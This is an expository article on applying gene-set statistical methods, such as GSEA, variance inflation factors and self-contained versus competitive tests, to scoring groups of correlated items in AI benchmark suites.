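# Scoring groups of correlated benchmark items: gene-set methods and AI evaluation suites

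## Genes, benchmark items and the reason for scoring them in groups

Gene-set analysis is a family of statistical methods from genomics, the study of all of an organism's genes. Analysts use these methods to test a group of related genes as a unit instead of testing each gene alone. Single genes usually give weak signals, and the activity of genes with a shared function tends to rise and fall together.

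People who evaluate AI systems face much the same problem. They test a language model on hundreds or thousands of questions, many of which share a passage, template, skill or grader, so the model tends to pass or fail those questions together. Counting every question as separate evidence makes an evaluator overconfident, but looking only at the overall average misses much of what changed. Scoring questions in groups is a compromise between the two, and genomics researchers have used this approach with genes for more than twenty years.

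### What an evaluation suite records

An evaluation suite is a collection of tests of what a model can do or how safely it behaves. The smallest unit that gets a score is an *item*, which is a single question, task or prompt. MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, has 14,000 items in 57 subjects, from chemistry to philosophy. An item is usually scored 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The scores of several models fit into a table with one row per model and one column per item. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) calls this table the *response matrix*. The suite average is the mean of a row, and for many benchmarks it is the number evaluators report.

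Building the matrix takes some judgement. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) began with 37 models and 513 items from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. It excluded eight models that had too few valid answers, for reasons such as safety filters, failed runs and rate limits. It also excluded 85 items that every remaining model had failed, since such items cannot distinguish between models. That left 29 models and 428 items, or 12,412 cells, and the study counted the 90 blank cells as wrong answers. Because models' answers are partly random, some evaluators give a model the same item many times and record the proportion of correct answers in the cell instead of a 1 or a 0. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses such proportions for a series of models ordered from weakest to strongest on the task.

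Evaluators lose a lot of information when they keep only the average score. About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, turned out to be invalid. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after the benchmark was revised.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examines a task from bAbI, an older set of reasoning puzzles. The task's designers meant it to test basic deduction, using short stories about which animals fear which. The researchers grouped 1,000 of its items by how scores varied across models and found three clusters, which largely matched the animal in the correct answer. A model's "deduction" score therefore depended partly on which animals it tended to name, and the average score could not have revealed this. The paper criticizes evaluators for routinely discarding item results once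 they have the aggregate. To show that this is unnecessary, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items from 444 models.

Gains and losses can also cancel out. If one group of 40 items in a 1,000-item suite, such as the questions on drug interactions, falls from 80% correct to 50%, the suite average drops by only 1.2 points. A gain of 1.25 points on the other 960 items would offset that drop.

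### What a gene-expression experiment records

A cell uses a gene by making RNA copies of it, and biologists call the amount of RNA the gene's expression. By the early 2000s, laboratories routinely used microarrays, chips that measure the expression of thousands of genes at once. The measurements go into a matrix with one row per gene and one column per biological sample (Maleki, Ovens and colleagues, 2020, *Gene Set Analysis*). This is the layout of the response matrix with rows and columns swapped. A sample might be a piece of muscle or tumour from one patient. The samples come from two conditions, such as diseased and healthy or treated and untreated, and the biologist wants to know what differs between them.

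The obvious method tests one gene at a time. The biologist compares the gene's expression in the two conditions and computes a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the condition had no effect. With 20,000 genes and the usual cutoff of 0.05, about 1,000 would pass by chance even if none truly differed, so the biologist has to tighten the cutoff. The simplest way, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cutoff by the number of tests. The stricter cutoff excludes weak but real differences along with the false ones.

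A 2003 study of type 2 diabetes became the standard illustration. The researchers measured more than 22,000 genes in muscle from 43 men, some with diabetes and some without. Emmert-Streib and Glazko (2011) recount in *Pathway Analysis of Expression Data* that no individual gene differed between the two groups, but the genes for oxidative phosphorylation, the process by which cells turn nutrients into usable energy, had lower expression as a set in diabetic muscle. Of the 106 genes in the set, 94 had lower expression in the diabetic men, typically by only about 20%. This would be almost impossible by chance if each gene were a separate coin toss, but that calculation overstates the evidence because many of these genes also rise and fall together in healthy tissue.

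A 20% drop in one gene's expression is easily lost in the noise of a microarray, but the same drop across a whole pathway may still affect the cell. Subramanian, Tamayo and colleagues (2005) write in *Gene set enrichment analysis* that a 20% increase in the expression of every gene in a metabolic pathway may matter more than a twentyfold increase in a single gene.

### How gene-set analysis began

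Biologists had already tried to link genes to functions with over-representation analysis, which is still popular. They listed the genes that passed the cutoff and checked whether some function, such as DNA repair, appeared on the list more often than chance would explain. However, this method leaves out every gene that narrowly misses the cutoff, and for the diabetes data the list would have been empty.

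The diabetes researchers used a preliminary version of a different method, Gene Set Enrichment Analysis (GSEA), which needs no cutoff for single genes. The analyst ranks all the genes by how strongly they differ between the two conditions and tests whether the members of a set cluster near one end of the ranking. Subramanian and colleagues published a revised version in 2005. The diabetes finding held under the revised method, with a p-value of 0.008 and an estimated 4% chance of being a false positive after allowing for the number of sets tested.

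A *gene set* is a list of genes fixed in advance, usually because the genes share a biological function. Fixing the list first matters because an analyst who groups genes after seeing the results can find patterns in noise. The first catalogue, which Subramanian and colleagues released with their software, contained 1,325 sets that related genes in several different ways. Of these, 522 were based mainly on known pathways and 319 on position along the chromosomes. Most of the rest, 427 sets, were computed by grouping genes whose expression tracked that of a particular cancer-related gene.

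Researchers also hoped pooling would make studies agree, since lists of single genes often did not. Subramanian and colleagues examined two studies of lung cancer survival, one from Boston and one from Michigan, whose single-gene results had little in common. GSEA linked eight gene sets to poor outcome in the Boston data and eleven in the Michigan data, and four sets were on both lists. The agreement is real but modest, because two of the four sets concern closely related parts of the machinery for building proteins, and the threshold was lenient, admitting sets with up to an estimated one-in-four chance of being false positives.

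Statisticians soon proposed improvements. *On testing the significance of sets of genes* described GSEA's ranking statistic as reasonable but not necessary, and offered an alternative that was generally better at detecting real effects. By 2020 Maleki and colleagues could list more than 100 methods and tools. Among their reasons for the appeal of sets is the labour of interpreting single-gene results. A single-gene analysis may return hundreds or thousands of genes, and a researcher reading such a list is prone to find support for a hypothesis they already favoured.

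### Testing benchmark items one at a time

An evaluator who tests items one at a time has the same problem. Suppose a developer retrains a model and wants to know whether it has improved on a particular item. The old version passes 5 of 10 attempts and the new version passes 8 of 10. Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.35. If the retraining had no effect on the item, the 13 passes would still split at least this unevenly between the two versions in roughly one comparison in three.

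Correcting for multiple tests makes changes in single items even harder to detect. If the suite has 1,000 items, the Bonferroni cutoff falls from 0.05 to 0.00005. With ten attempts per version, an item that starts at 5 of 10 can't reach that cutoff, because even 10 of 10 afterwards gives a p-value of about 0.03. The only items that could pass are those that go from 0 of 10 to 10 of 10, or the reverse. The evaluator could run more attempts, but detecting a rise from 50% to 80% at that cutoff would take roughly 90 attempts with each version, or 180,000 for the whole suite. That may be practical for a multiple-choice quiz, but not for tasks on which an AI agent works for hours.

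Pooling helps here for the same reason as in genomics. Suppose 40 items draw on one skill, and passes per item rise from 5 in 10 attempts to an average of 6 in 10. For a single item that goes from 5 to 6, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 1. For the 40 items together, passes rise from 200 in 400 attempts to 240 in 400, and the p-value falls below 0.01. The evaluator also runs perhaps 25 tests instead of 1,000, so the correction for multiple tests is much less strict.

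Such a collection is an *item group*, which evaluators score together because they think its items share a source, a skill or a risk. The calculation above treats all 800 attempts as independent evidence about the skill, which can be badly wrong. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark about industrial maintenance, many questions derive from the same rule, so the questions provide only as much information as about 130 independent ones, a fortieth of their actual number.

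### How the terms correspond

The table pairs the main terms of a gene-expression study with their counterparts in an evaluation.

| Gene-expression study | AI evaluation | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | Item | Well: each is the smallest unit with its own measurement |
| Expression of one gene in one sample | Score of one model on one item | Fairly well: expression is a quantity, while a score is often just 1 or 0 |
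| Gene set | Item group | Well in use, though the grounds for grouping differ |
| Biological sample | Model, or one run of a model | Least exactly |
| Treatment contrast, such as diseased against healthy | Model comparison, such as before against after retraining | Well in form, but only as sound as the match between samples and models |

Samples in a gene study correspond only loosely to models in an evaluation. The diabetes study compared 18 diabetic men with 17 healthy ones, and each man was a separate case. A developer who compares a model before and after retraining has only one case on each side. Running each version ten times does not add cases, because ten runs of one model are like ten measurements of one patient. They can be used to estimate measurement noise, but not how much patients, or retrained models, differ from one another.

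An evaluator can instead test many models and treat each as a sample. But developers often build several models from one base model or on similar data, so two models may make the same mistakes for the same reason. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) reports a statistical test on 24 models that rejected the hypothesis that one underlying skill explained the pattern of right and wrong answers. The researchers then kept only one model from each group of related models, which left 19. The test no longer rejected the hypothesis for any of the 24 possible ways to choose which models to keep. This may be partly because a test on 19 models has less statistical power than a test on 24, and even the full test would usually have missed a second skill half as strong as the first. Still, a finding that depends on including a few closely related models is weak evidence about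 language models in general.

The number of models is also small. OpenEval has between 11 and 252 models per dataset, and *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* lists limited samples of models and violated statistical assumptions among the obstacles to borrowing methods from human testing. The same obstacles apply to gene-set methods that rely on many independent samples in each condition.

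As of December 2026, no published evaluation appears to have run a gene-set test on benchmark items, so the case for doing so rests on analogy. Most work that joins the two fields instead applies language models to genetics. In *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025) gave language models lists of genes and had them name the shared function. GPT-4 suggested a name close to the curated one in 73% of cases. *PhyloLM* (2024) uses the vocabulary of genetics but not its group tests. A "gene" there is a short piece of text, an "allele" is a model's continuation of it, and comparing alleles across models produces family trees of the models.

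Some evaluation research comes close to gene-set analysis without using its tests. *SkillEval* (2026) pairs a response matrix of 3,811 models and 9,523 items with a second matrix that assigns the items to 100 clusters of skills. One item, a puzzle about people trading books, requires a model to follow a sequence of events and keep track of who holds what. Models that had mastered both skills solved it 74% of the time, compared with 22–33% for models that had mastered only one. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) uses statistics closer to those of gene-set analysis. It looks for items that are unexpectedly easy or hard for one family of models, estimates these effects separately in two halves of the data, and checks the agreement between the halves against 500 random reshufflings. GSEA also uses reshuffling to judge significance, but it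 tests a whole set of genes.

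## How correlation within a group inflates the evidence

The p-value below 0.01 for the 40 items that draw on one skill was calculated on the assumption that attempts were independent. The size of the group and the average correlation between its members determine how much correlation weakens such a result.

### The variance of a group mean

Suppose m item scores all have the same variance, σ², which measures how much each score would vary by chance if the evaluator repeated the measurement. Each score could be a result on one question, or the change in that result between two versions of a model.

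The variance of the sum has a term for each score and a term for each pair. The m single scores contribute σ² each. Each pair contributes its covariance, which is the pair's correlation times σ². Counting each pair in both orders gives m(m − 1) of these terms. With ρ for the average correlation over all pairs,

variance of the sum = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ².

The mean is the sum divided by m, so its variance is this quantity divided by m²:

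variance of the mean = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor, σ²/m, is the variance the mean would have if the scores were independent. The bracket is the *variance inflation factor* (VIF), the ratio of the actual variance to that value. The formula uses only the average correlation, so it still holds when some pairs are strongly correlated and others not at all. Dividing m by the VIF gives the *effective number of items*, the number of independent items whose mean would be equally precise.

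Suppose a group has 100 items and ρ is 0.05. A correlation that weak barely helps predict one item from another, but each item is correlated with 99 others, so the VIF is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. The 100 items are only as informative as 16.8 independent ones, and the standard error of their mean is √5.95 ≈ 2.4 times what an evaluator would calculate by assuming independence.

If the changes on the 40 items have the same average correlation of 0.05, the VIF is 2.95 and the p-value rises to about 0.10, so the result is no longer significant at the 0.05 level.

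Adding more items of the same kind soon adds little evidence. As m grows, the individual scores' contribution to the variance of the mean shrinks towards zero, but the pairs' contribution approaches ρσ². The effective number of items therefore can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 20 in this example. Expanding the group from 100 items to 1,000 would raise it only from 16.8 to 19.6.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a paper on people's votes about which of two models answered better, rearranges the formula to find how many observations a given precision requires. With ρ at 0.05, an evaluator needs 19 items to match 10 independent ones, 57 to match 15, and 361 to match 19, and no number of items can match 20. This limit applies to a single group, so an evaluator who wants to measure reading comprehension more precisely should add new passages instead of more questions on the old ones.

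### The design effect in survey sampling

Survey researchers faced this problem long before geneticists did. Interviewing ten households in one village is cheaper than visiting ten villages, but neighbours resemble one another. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, credit the statistician Leslie Kish with coining the term "design effect" in 1965. The design effect is the variance of an estimate under the actual sampling plan, divided by the variance it would have in a simple random sample of the same size. For clusters of equal size, it is the VIF, where m is the number of households interviewed per cluster. Many papers on AI evaluation use Kish's term.

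The correlation depends on the question asked. Kalton and colleagues put ρ near zero for age and sex and at perhaps 0.03 to 0.05 for many other variables. It is much higher for variables such as access to a clinic, because either everyone in a village has access or no one does.

Kish, Groves and Krotki (1975), in *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys*, computed design effects for about 30 to 40 variables in each of eight surveys. They advised researchers planning a new survey to borrow ρ from an old one rather than the design effect, because the design effect also depends on cluster size. In one example, clusters of 50 people with ρ at 0.10 give a design effect of 5.9. A subgroup that makes up a fifth of the sample has ten members per cluster, and its design effect is about 2.1, even after a small upward adjustment to ρ. Likewise, a VIF measured with 50 questions per template would be far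 too large for an evaluation suite with five per template, though the underlying ρ might carry over.

When clusters vary in size, the large ones raise the design effect more than their number suggests, so Kalton and colleagues replace m with a weighted average size, the sum of the squared sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. For clusters of 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 with ρ at 0.05, the ordinary average size of 20 gives a design effect of 1.95, and the weighted average of 26 gives 2.25.

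The other complication is unequal variance. *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression* describes the assumption of equal variances as invalid for most gene sets and offers a method that doesn't need it. Benchmark items also have unequal variances. An item that a model passes half the time has a variance of 0.25, compared with 0.0475 for one it passes 95% of the time. When variances are unequal, the exact inflation is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by the sum of the variances alone.

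### From a wider spread to false positives

A two-sided test at the 5% level indicates a change when the group mean is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In the example of 100 items, the true standard error is 2.44 times the one the analyst uses, so the cutoff is only 0.80 true standard errors from zero. If nothing has changed, a normally distributed mean falls beyond that cutoff, in either direction, about 42% of the time.

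Simulation results are close to this figure. In *Camera*, Wu and Smyth (2012) simulated 10,000 datasets, each with 10,000 genes measured in two groups of four arrays (one biological sample per array). No gene truly differed between the groups. The 100 genes in the test set had a correlation of 0.05 with one another, and the other 9,900 were uncorrelated. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, four existing gene-set tests gave false positives between 37% and 42% of the time.

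| Nominal false-positive rate | Rate calculated from the VIF | Range across the four tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29% | 24–28% |
| 2% | 34% | 29–33% |
| 5% | 42% | 37–42% |
| 10% | 50% | 45–50% |

The lowest rates came from PAGE, a test that averages raw differences in expression. The variance of these differences differs from gene to gene, so the simple formula is only approximate for PAGE. Wu and Smyth's correlation-adjusted test, CAMERA, stayed just under 5%.

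All four tests failed for the same reason. They compare a set's mean with the means of random sets of the same size, or use a formula that gives nearly the same answer. Random sets from these data consist almost entirely of uncorrelated genes, so their means vary little. The mean of a correlated set varies more by chance, and the tests report this extra variation as a real difference.

The table also shows that stricter cutoffs protect against false positives less than their nominal rates imply. The actual rate is about eight times the nominal rate at 5%, but 29 times at 1%. If an evaluator tests 25 item groups, each with 100 items and ρ at 0.05, and applies a Bonferroni cutoff of 0.002, each group still has about a 20% chance of a false positive. If the groups vary independently, the chance of at least one false positive is over 99%.

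### Shuffled labels in 202 real datasets

Real gene sets vary in size and have uneven correlations, so a simulation with a single value of ρ could mislead. *Heading Down the Wrong Pathway* (Gatti, Barry and colleagues, 2010) instead used real measurements from 202 datasets in the Gene Expression Omnibus, a public archive. Each dataset had at least 20 samples, and together they contained 8,656 arrays. The data came from two human and two mouse microarray platforms and covered cancers, other diseases, tissues and cell lines.

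For each dataset, they shuffled the labels marking each sample's condition 10,000 times. Shuffling breaks any real link between the genes and the condition but preserves the correlations between genes, because each sample keeps all of its measurements. After each shuffle, they listed the genes with p-values of 0.05 or below and ran a standard over-representation test on each gene set. Any set that was still significant after a Bonferroni correction for the number of sets was a false positive.

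The Bonferroni correction should have kept the share of shuffles with at least one significant set to 5% or less, but that share was often above 50% and sometimes above 80%. It was higher still when Gatti and colleagues used a more lenient correction common in genomics. These figures are for a whole analysis of many sets, so they are not directly comparable with Wu and Smyth's 42%, which is for a single set.

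Over-representation tests count significant genes instead of averaging their scores, but correlation affects counts the same way. In a set of 100 genes, about five should pass a 0.05 cutoff by chance. If the genes vary together, they tend to pass together, so one shuffle may produce none and another 20. Gatti and colleagues derived the same VIF formula for the count, where ρ is now the correlation between passing on one gene and passing on another. The sets with the most inflated variance also had the most false positives. *The Limitations of Simple Gene Set Enrichment Analysis Assuming Gene Independence* (2011) reports inflation of roughly 1 to 6 in these datasets, so the example of 100 items is near the upper end.

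Gatti and colleagues corrected the problem by comparing each set's result with the results for that same set under shuffled labels, which restored the intended false-positive rate. A version of globaltest, a test that models the correlation mathematically, did less well. They tried it briefly on 1,000 shuffles of one dataset, and it found at least one significant set in 94% of them. They advised checking any method that accounts for correlation on shuffled data before trusting it. They conceded that very small studies have too few samples to shuffle. A developer with only one model from before retraining and one from after has the same problem.

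### Why correlation is not confirmation

Some researchers had reasoned that when many genes from one pathway appear on the list of significant genes, this can hardly be chance, and that the correlation among these genes makes the pathway's involvement more plausible. The PAGE paper argued that finding sets of jointly regulated genes is of interest in itself.

Gatti and colleagues replied that this would make sense only if the correlation was informative about the experiment at hand, as it would be if a set's genes varied together in diabetic muscle but not elsewhere. They therefore measured the average correlation within each gene set across all their datasets. The sets ranked in much the same order from one platform to another, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.86. Correlation was largely a stable property of the set across conditions, so it could not confirm a finding about any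 one of them.

They then compared the shuffled data with the real data and found that the sets that most often came out significant under random labels were also the ones that ordinary tests most often reported in the actual experiments. Those reports may still be right, since genes that vary together may also respond to a treatment together, and Gatti and colleagues acknowledged that they did not know which reports were correct. But the overlap weakens the usual defence that several studies have found the same pathway, because a set of highly correlated genes can come out significant by chance in many studies and appear to have been replicated.

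The same mistake could easily occur in AI evaluation. Suppose 50 questions share an unusual answer format that models handle erratically. The group's average would jump up or down with each new model, and a naive test would repeatedly show a change in the skill the questions were meant to measure. An evaluator could mistake these format-driven changes for proof that the skill is volatile.

One weakness in Gatti and colleagues' argument is that they measured total correlation, which includes any joint response to the conditions under study. Wu and Smyth removed the average effect of each condition first and measured what remained. They used three datasets chosen to range from very varied samples to nearly identical ones:

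- 94 breast tumours of six subtypes
- 12 arrays of breast-tissue cells from three people, sorted into four types
- 35 arrays of blood stem cells from laboratory mice, with genetically identical animals within each strain

Across all genes, the average correlation was below 0.003 in every dataset, but within gene sets it was nearly always positive and reached 0.71. Of more than 3,200 sets, 96% had positive correlation in the tumour data and 86% in the human cell data. Even in the mouse data, where the samples should differ least, nearly half of the variance inflation factors (VIFs) were significantly above 1. Wu and Smyth concluded that researchers can't routinely ignore the correlation, even in tightly controlled experiments. They regard it as background co-regulation unrelated to the treatment, and think a test should discount it.

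The discount can be very large in sets with many members. Taguchi and Turki (2026), in *Reduced Detection of Human Orphan Gene Transcripts in Disease Tissue*, studied RNA copies from genes that have no recognizable counterpart in other species. In one group of patients, they estimated a correlation of 0.185 among 1,538 transcripts. This gave a VIF of 285, so the set held only as much information as 5.4 independent transcripts. In another group, the correlation was only 0.020, but with 611 transcripts the VIF still exceeded 13. Taguchi and Turki caution that 285 may be too high because they estimated the correlation from few patients.

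Correcting for correlation can make a test miss real effects. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* examined seven datasets in which a test that assumed independence had found both a true gene set and a false one. A correlation-adjusted test removed the false set in all seven but also missed the true set in two. Some of the uncorrected test's apparent power came from understating the uncertainty.

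### When the naive error is too wide

ρ is negative when a gain on one item tends to come with a loss on another. The VIF then falls below 1, and an analyst who assumes independence overstates the uncertainty.

Safety suites could easily contain negatively correlated items. For example, a suite might have 50 pairs of prompts, each with a harmful request that the model should refuse and a harmless look-alike that it should answer. A model that becomes more cautious will pass more of the harmful requests and fail more of the harmless ones. If the correlation within each pair is −0.5 and different pairs are independent, the average correlation over all 100 items is only about −0.005, because most pairings are between unrelated prompts. But the VIF is 0.5, so the naive standard error is about 1.4 times the correct one.

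A test at the nominal 5% level would then give a false positive only about 0.6% of the time, but it would also miss more real changes. If a correct test would detect a given change 80% of the time, the naive test would detect it only about half the time.

A variance can't be negative, so ρ can't be lower than −1/(m − 1), or about −0.01 for 100 items. In a large group, a negative ρ is therefore always close to zero and hard to tell from noise. When Wu and Smyth simulated sets of 40 uncorrelated genes, the estimates of ρ had a standard deviation of 0.007, enough to shift the VIF by about 0.27 in either direction. Kalton and colleagues note that estimates of ρ in household surveys are often negative, although a truly negative ρ is unlikely.

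Many analysts therefore treat negative correlation estimates as zero, as *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain* does for gene sets and *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) does for benchmark items. This is a sensible precaution when there is no reason to expect a trade-off between items. But it loses precision for a suite built from opposing pairs, where the evaluator would do better to average each pair first and treat the pairs as the units.

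Correlated scores can also make a comparison between models more precise, even when ρ is positive. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), four models answered each of 120 prompts five times. Answers to the same prompt resembled one another, so for estimating the overall rate, the 2,400 answers carried only about as much information as 407 independent ones. But every model answered the same prompts, so the effect of a prompt that is hard for all of them largely cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one model's score from another's. Applying the design effect to that difference would increase its estimated error, when the shared prompts should reduce it.

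The ρ in the formula must therefore be the correlation between the quantities the evaluator averages. When comparing two models, these are the item-by-item differences, whose correlation may be far smaller than that of the raw scores. Even a small correlation can matter in a large group. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* found a median correlation of 0.001 within the subjects of one benchmark, but with about 859 items per subject, the median design effect was 1.88.

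## Two questions a group test can ask

An evaluator who allows for correlation gets a realistic standard error for a group's change, but must also decide what to compare that change with. Suppose retraining raises a model's pass rate by five percentage points on almost every item in a suite, including the 40 items on drug interactions. Those 40 items clearly improved, but no more than the others, so the result is no evidence that the model learned anything about drugs in particular.

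Goeman and Bühlmann (2007) named these two comparisons in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*. A *self-contained test* checks whether anything in the group changed, without comparing it with other items. A *competitive test* checks whether the group changed more than the items outside it.

### The two null hypotheses

A null hypothesis is the statement that a test tries to reject. Write G for the genes in the set and Gᶜ for all the other genes in the experiment. Goeman and Bühlmann define the two hypotheses loosely as follows:

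- Self-contained: no gene in G differs in expression between the two conditions.
- Competitive: genes in G differ between the conditions at most as often as genes in Gᶜ.

Both statements are about real differences, not which genes pass a cutoff. If the first is true, the second must be too, because a set with no real differences can't have more than its share of them. The self-contained hypothesis is therefore easier to reject. Tian, Greenberg and colleagues (2005), in *Discovering statistically significant pathways in expression profiling studies*, ran both kinds of test on 926 gene sets in muscle from healthy people and from patients with an inflammatory disease. The self-contained test found 829 significant sets and the competitive test found 272.

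Wu and Smyth state the hypotheses in terms of the size of the differences instead of their number, which suits benchmark scores better. In an evaluation, let δⱼ be the true change in a model's pass rate on item j. Then the hypotheses are

self-contained: δⱼ = 0 for every item j in G;

competitive: the mean of δⱼ over G equals the mean of δⱼ over Gᶜ.

An evaluator can use a group test to find out whether a skill changed at all, or whether it changed more or less than the rest of the suite.

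In Wu and Smyth's version of the competitive test, a group can be significant because its scores did not change. If most of the suite gains five points and the items on refusing dangerous requests gain nothing, the self-contained hypothesis is true for those items and the competitive one is false. A one-sided test for larger gains would not detect this, so a developer who wants to know whether safety is improving as much as capability needs a two-sided test.

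Changes within a group can also cancel out. If half the items rise by ten points and half fall by ten, the self-contained hypothesis is false, but the group mean stays the same and a test based on the mean would not detect the changes. Wu and Smyth therefore also give a competitive hypothesis about the average absolute change, which ignores direction.

Goeman and Bühlmann prefer self-contained tests, partly because these extend the ordinary test of a single gene. When a set has only one gene, their self-contained test agrees with the test of that gene. A competitive test may disagree, because its result also depends on how many other genes changed. A self-contained test also works on the set of all genes, where a competitive test is impossible because no genes remain outside the set for comparison. An evaluator could likewise test the whole suite to check whether retraining changed anything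 before examining separate groups.

A drawback of self-contained tests is that they can detect too much. So many genes differ between cancerous and normal tissue that nearly every set contains some of them, and a biologist learns little when the test rejects the null hypothesis for a set. A comparison between two generations of language models would probably have the same problem.

### What each kind of shuffling preserves

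Analysts often shuffle either the item labels or the sample labels to find out what group scores would arise if the null hypothesis were true.

Shuffling item labels keeps every item's statistic unchanged but assigns the items to groups at random. For a group of 40 items, the analyst draws thousands of random sets of 40 from the suite and counts how many have a mean change at least as large as the group's. This test is competitive because the random sets reflect how the whole suite behaved. But the random sets lack the correlation within the real group, which is why the tests that Wu and Smyth simulated gave so many false positives.

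Tian and colleagues illustrate the problem with three genes unrelated to the condition under study. Two have a correlation of 0.95 with each other, and the third is independent. If an analyst ranks the three by their test statistics, the correlated pair will usually have neighbouring ranks and will seldom come first and third. In a random draw, every pair of ranks is equally likely, so the correlated pair lands together at one end of the ranking more often than it would by random draw.

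Goeman and Bühlmann simulated an extreme case in which all 100 genes in a set had identical expression and none truly differed between the conditions. Either all 100 genes passed the 0.05 cutoff or none did. In 5% of the sets, an over-representation test gave a p-value of practically zero, so no correction for multiple testing could have removed these false positives. A group of 100 lightly reworded copies of one question could behave similarly.

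Gatti and colleagues shuffled the sample labels, which preserves the correlation between genes. In an evaluation, the analyst would shuffle the "before" and "after" labels among the models, then recalculate every item statistic and the group score.

However, this shuffle changes the hypothesis. It breaks the link between retraining and every item in the suite, so the analyst compares the observed score with what would be expected if retraining had affected no items. A small p-value is evidence of some change, but not of a larger change than in other groups.

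*On testing the significance of sets of genes* demonstrates this with data on 3,226 genes from 15 breast-cancer patients in two classes. The researchers picked 129 sets of 25 genes at random, so no set had any special connection with the disease. A test using shuffled sample labels still classed 113 of them as enriched. The standardized differences between the classes had a standard deviation of 1.43 across all the genes, compared with about 1.01 after shuffling, so almost any set of 25 genes looked unusual.

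The paper's remedy, *restandardization*, uses both kinds of shuffling. The analyst calculates how many standard deviations a set's score lies from the average for random genes, and does the same in each dataset with shuffled sample labels. A set is significant only if it stands out from the other genes more than it does in the shuffled data. The researchers concede that the method is imperfect but say some compromise of this kind is necessary.

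| | Shuffling item labels | Shuffling sample labels |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | Which items belong to the group | Which models count as "before" and "after" |
| Correlation between items | Lost | Kept |
| Null hypothesis | The group is a random draw from the suite | No item's score depends on the label |
| Apparent sample size | Number of items | Number of models |
| Matching repeat of the study | New items, same models | New models, same items |

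Goeman and Bühlmann's main objection to shuffling genes concerns the last row. A biologist who repeats an experiment recruits new patients and measures the same genes, but a p-value from shuffled genes applies to a repeat with the same patients and new genes, which no biologist would carry out. As a warning, Goeman and Bühlmann cite a method whose developers claimed it could give meaningful results from a single pair of subjects. Such a result could show that the genes in a set differed consistently between those two people, but not that they would differ in the same way between another pair.

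This objection has less force in AI evaluation. Evaluators do write new items, and the questions in a benchmark usually stand for a much larger body of possible questions. A company deciding whether to release a particular model wants to know about that model, not about others it might have trained. Treating the items as the sample is then reasonable, as long as the evaluator draws whole passages or templates instead of single items. But a claim about a training method, such as that a kind of fine-tuning improves medical knowledge, also covers models that don't exist yet. Testing it requires several independently trained models with the fine-tuning and several without it.

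Few evaluators will have that many. *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression* warns that shuffling sample labels performs poorly with fewer than about seven samples per group, because there are too few ways to rearrange the labels. With three models per group, there are only 20 arrangements, so a one-sided p-value can't fall below 0.05, and with one model per group it can't fall below 0.5. When samples are scarce, Subramanian and colleagues let users of their software shuffle genes instead. They acknowledge that this ignores correlation between genes and may produce false positives, but consider it useful for generating hypotheses.

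### Why GSEA is a hybrid

GSEA's score is competitive because it depends on how the set's members rank among all the genes, but its p-value comes from shuffling sample labels, as in a self-contained test.

The shuffled data represent the hypothesis that no gene differs, inside or outside the set. Goeman and Bühlmann point out that this is only a special case of the competitive hypothesis. GSEA's false-positive rate is guaranteed in that case, but it is unclear when many genes differ and those in the set differ about as much as the rest.

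The mismatch may also make GSEA less sensitive. Tian and colleagues reanalysed the diabetes data using their own tests and the preliminary version of GSEA, to which they added a normalization step. Their own procedure identified eight gene sets at the 5% level, while no set reached even the 10% level with GSEA's score. The genes for oxidative phosphorylation still ranked first. Goeman and Bühlmann suspect that the mismatch is also why GSEA's user guide recommends a lenient significance threshold.

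Statisticians disagree about what to do instead. Goeman and Bühlmann recommend self-contained tests with shuffled sample labels. *On testing the significance of sets of genes* treats GSEA's comparison with other genes as a strength because it partly achieves what restandardization does. Wu and Smyth consider the hybrid hypothesis too hard to interpret. Their test, CAMERA, tests the competitive hypothesis without shuffling and can work with few samples.

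### How much the choice matters in practice

Geistlinger, Csaba and colleagues (2020) compared ten widely used methods, six competitive and four self-contained, in *Toward a gold standard for benchmarking gene set enrichment analysis*. They assembled 75 datasets on 42 diseases but tested the methods on only 57, because the other 18 were cancer datasets with too few normal tissue samples for comparison.

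The methods gave very different results. After correction for multiple testing, two self-contained methods, globaltest and SAM-GS, often reported every gene set as significant, while four competitive methods, including GSEA, often reported none.

The results for the self-contained methods depended heavily on how many genes differed overall. In the 15 cancer datasets that used RNA sequencing, between 34% and 79% of all genes differed between tumour and normal tissue. Geistlinger and colleagues also drew random gene sets from a study of two types of leukaemia. Every random set of more than 50 genes was significant under Globaltest and SAM-GS.

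These results may have been correct. A random set of 50 genes will probably include some that differ between two quite different leukaemias, and then the self-contained hypothesis is false. When Geistlinger and colleagues shuffled the patients' labels so that no gene was truly linked to the type of leukaemia, the false-positive rate was on average close to the intended 5%, although the self-contained methods went well above it in some shuffles. They advise researchers who use a self-contained test to report what fraction of all genes differ. An evaluator could likewise report how much of the whole suite changed.

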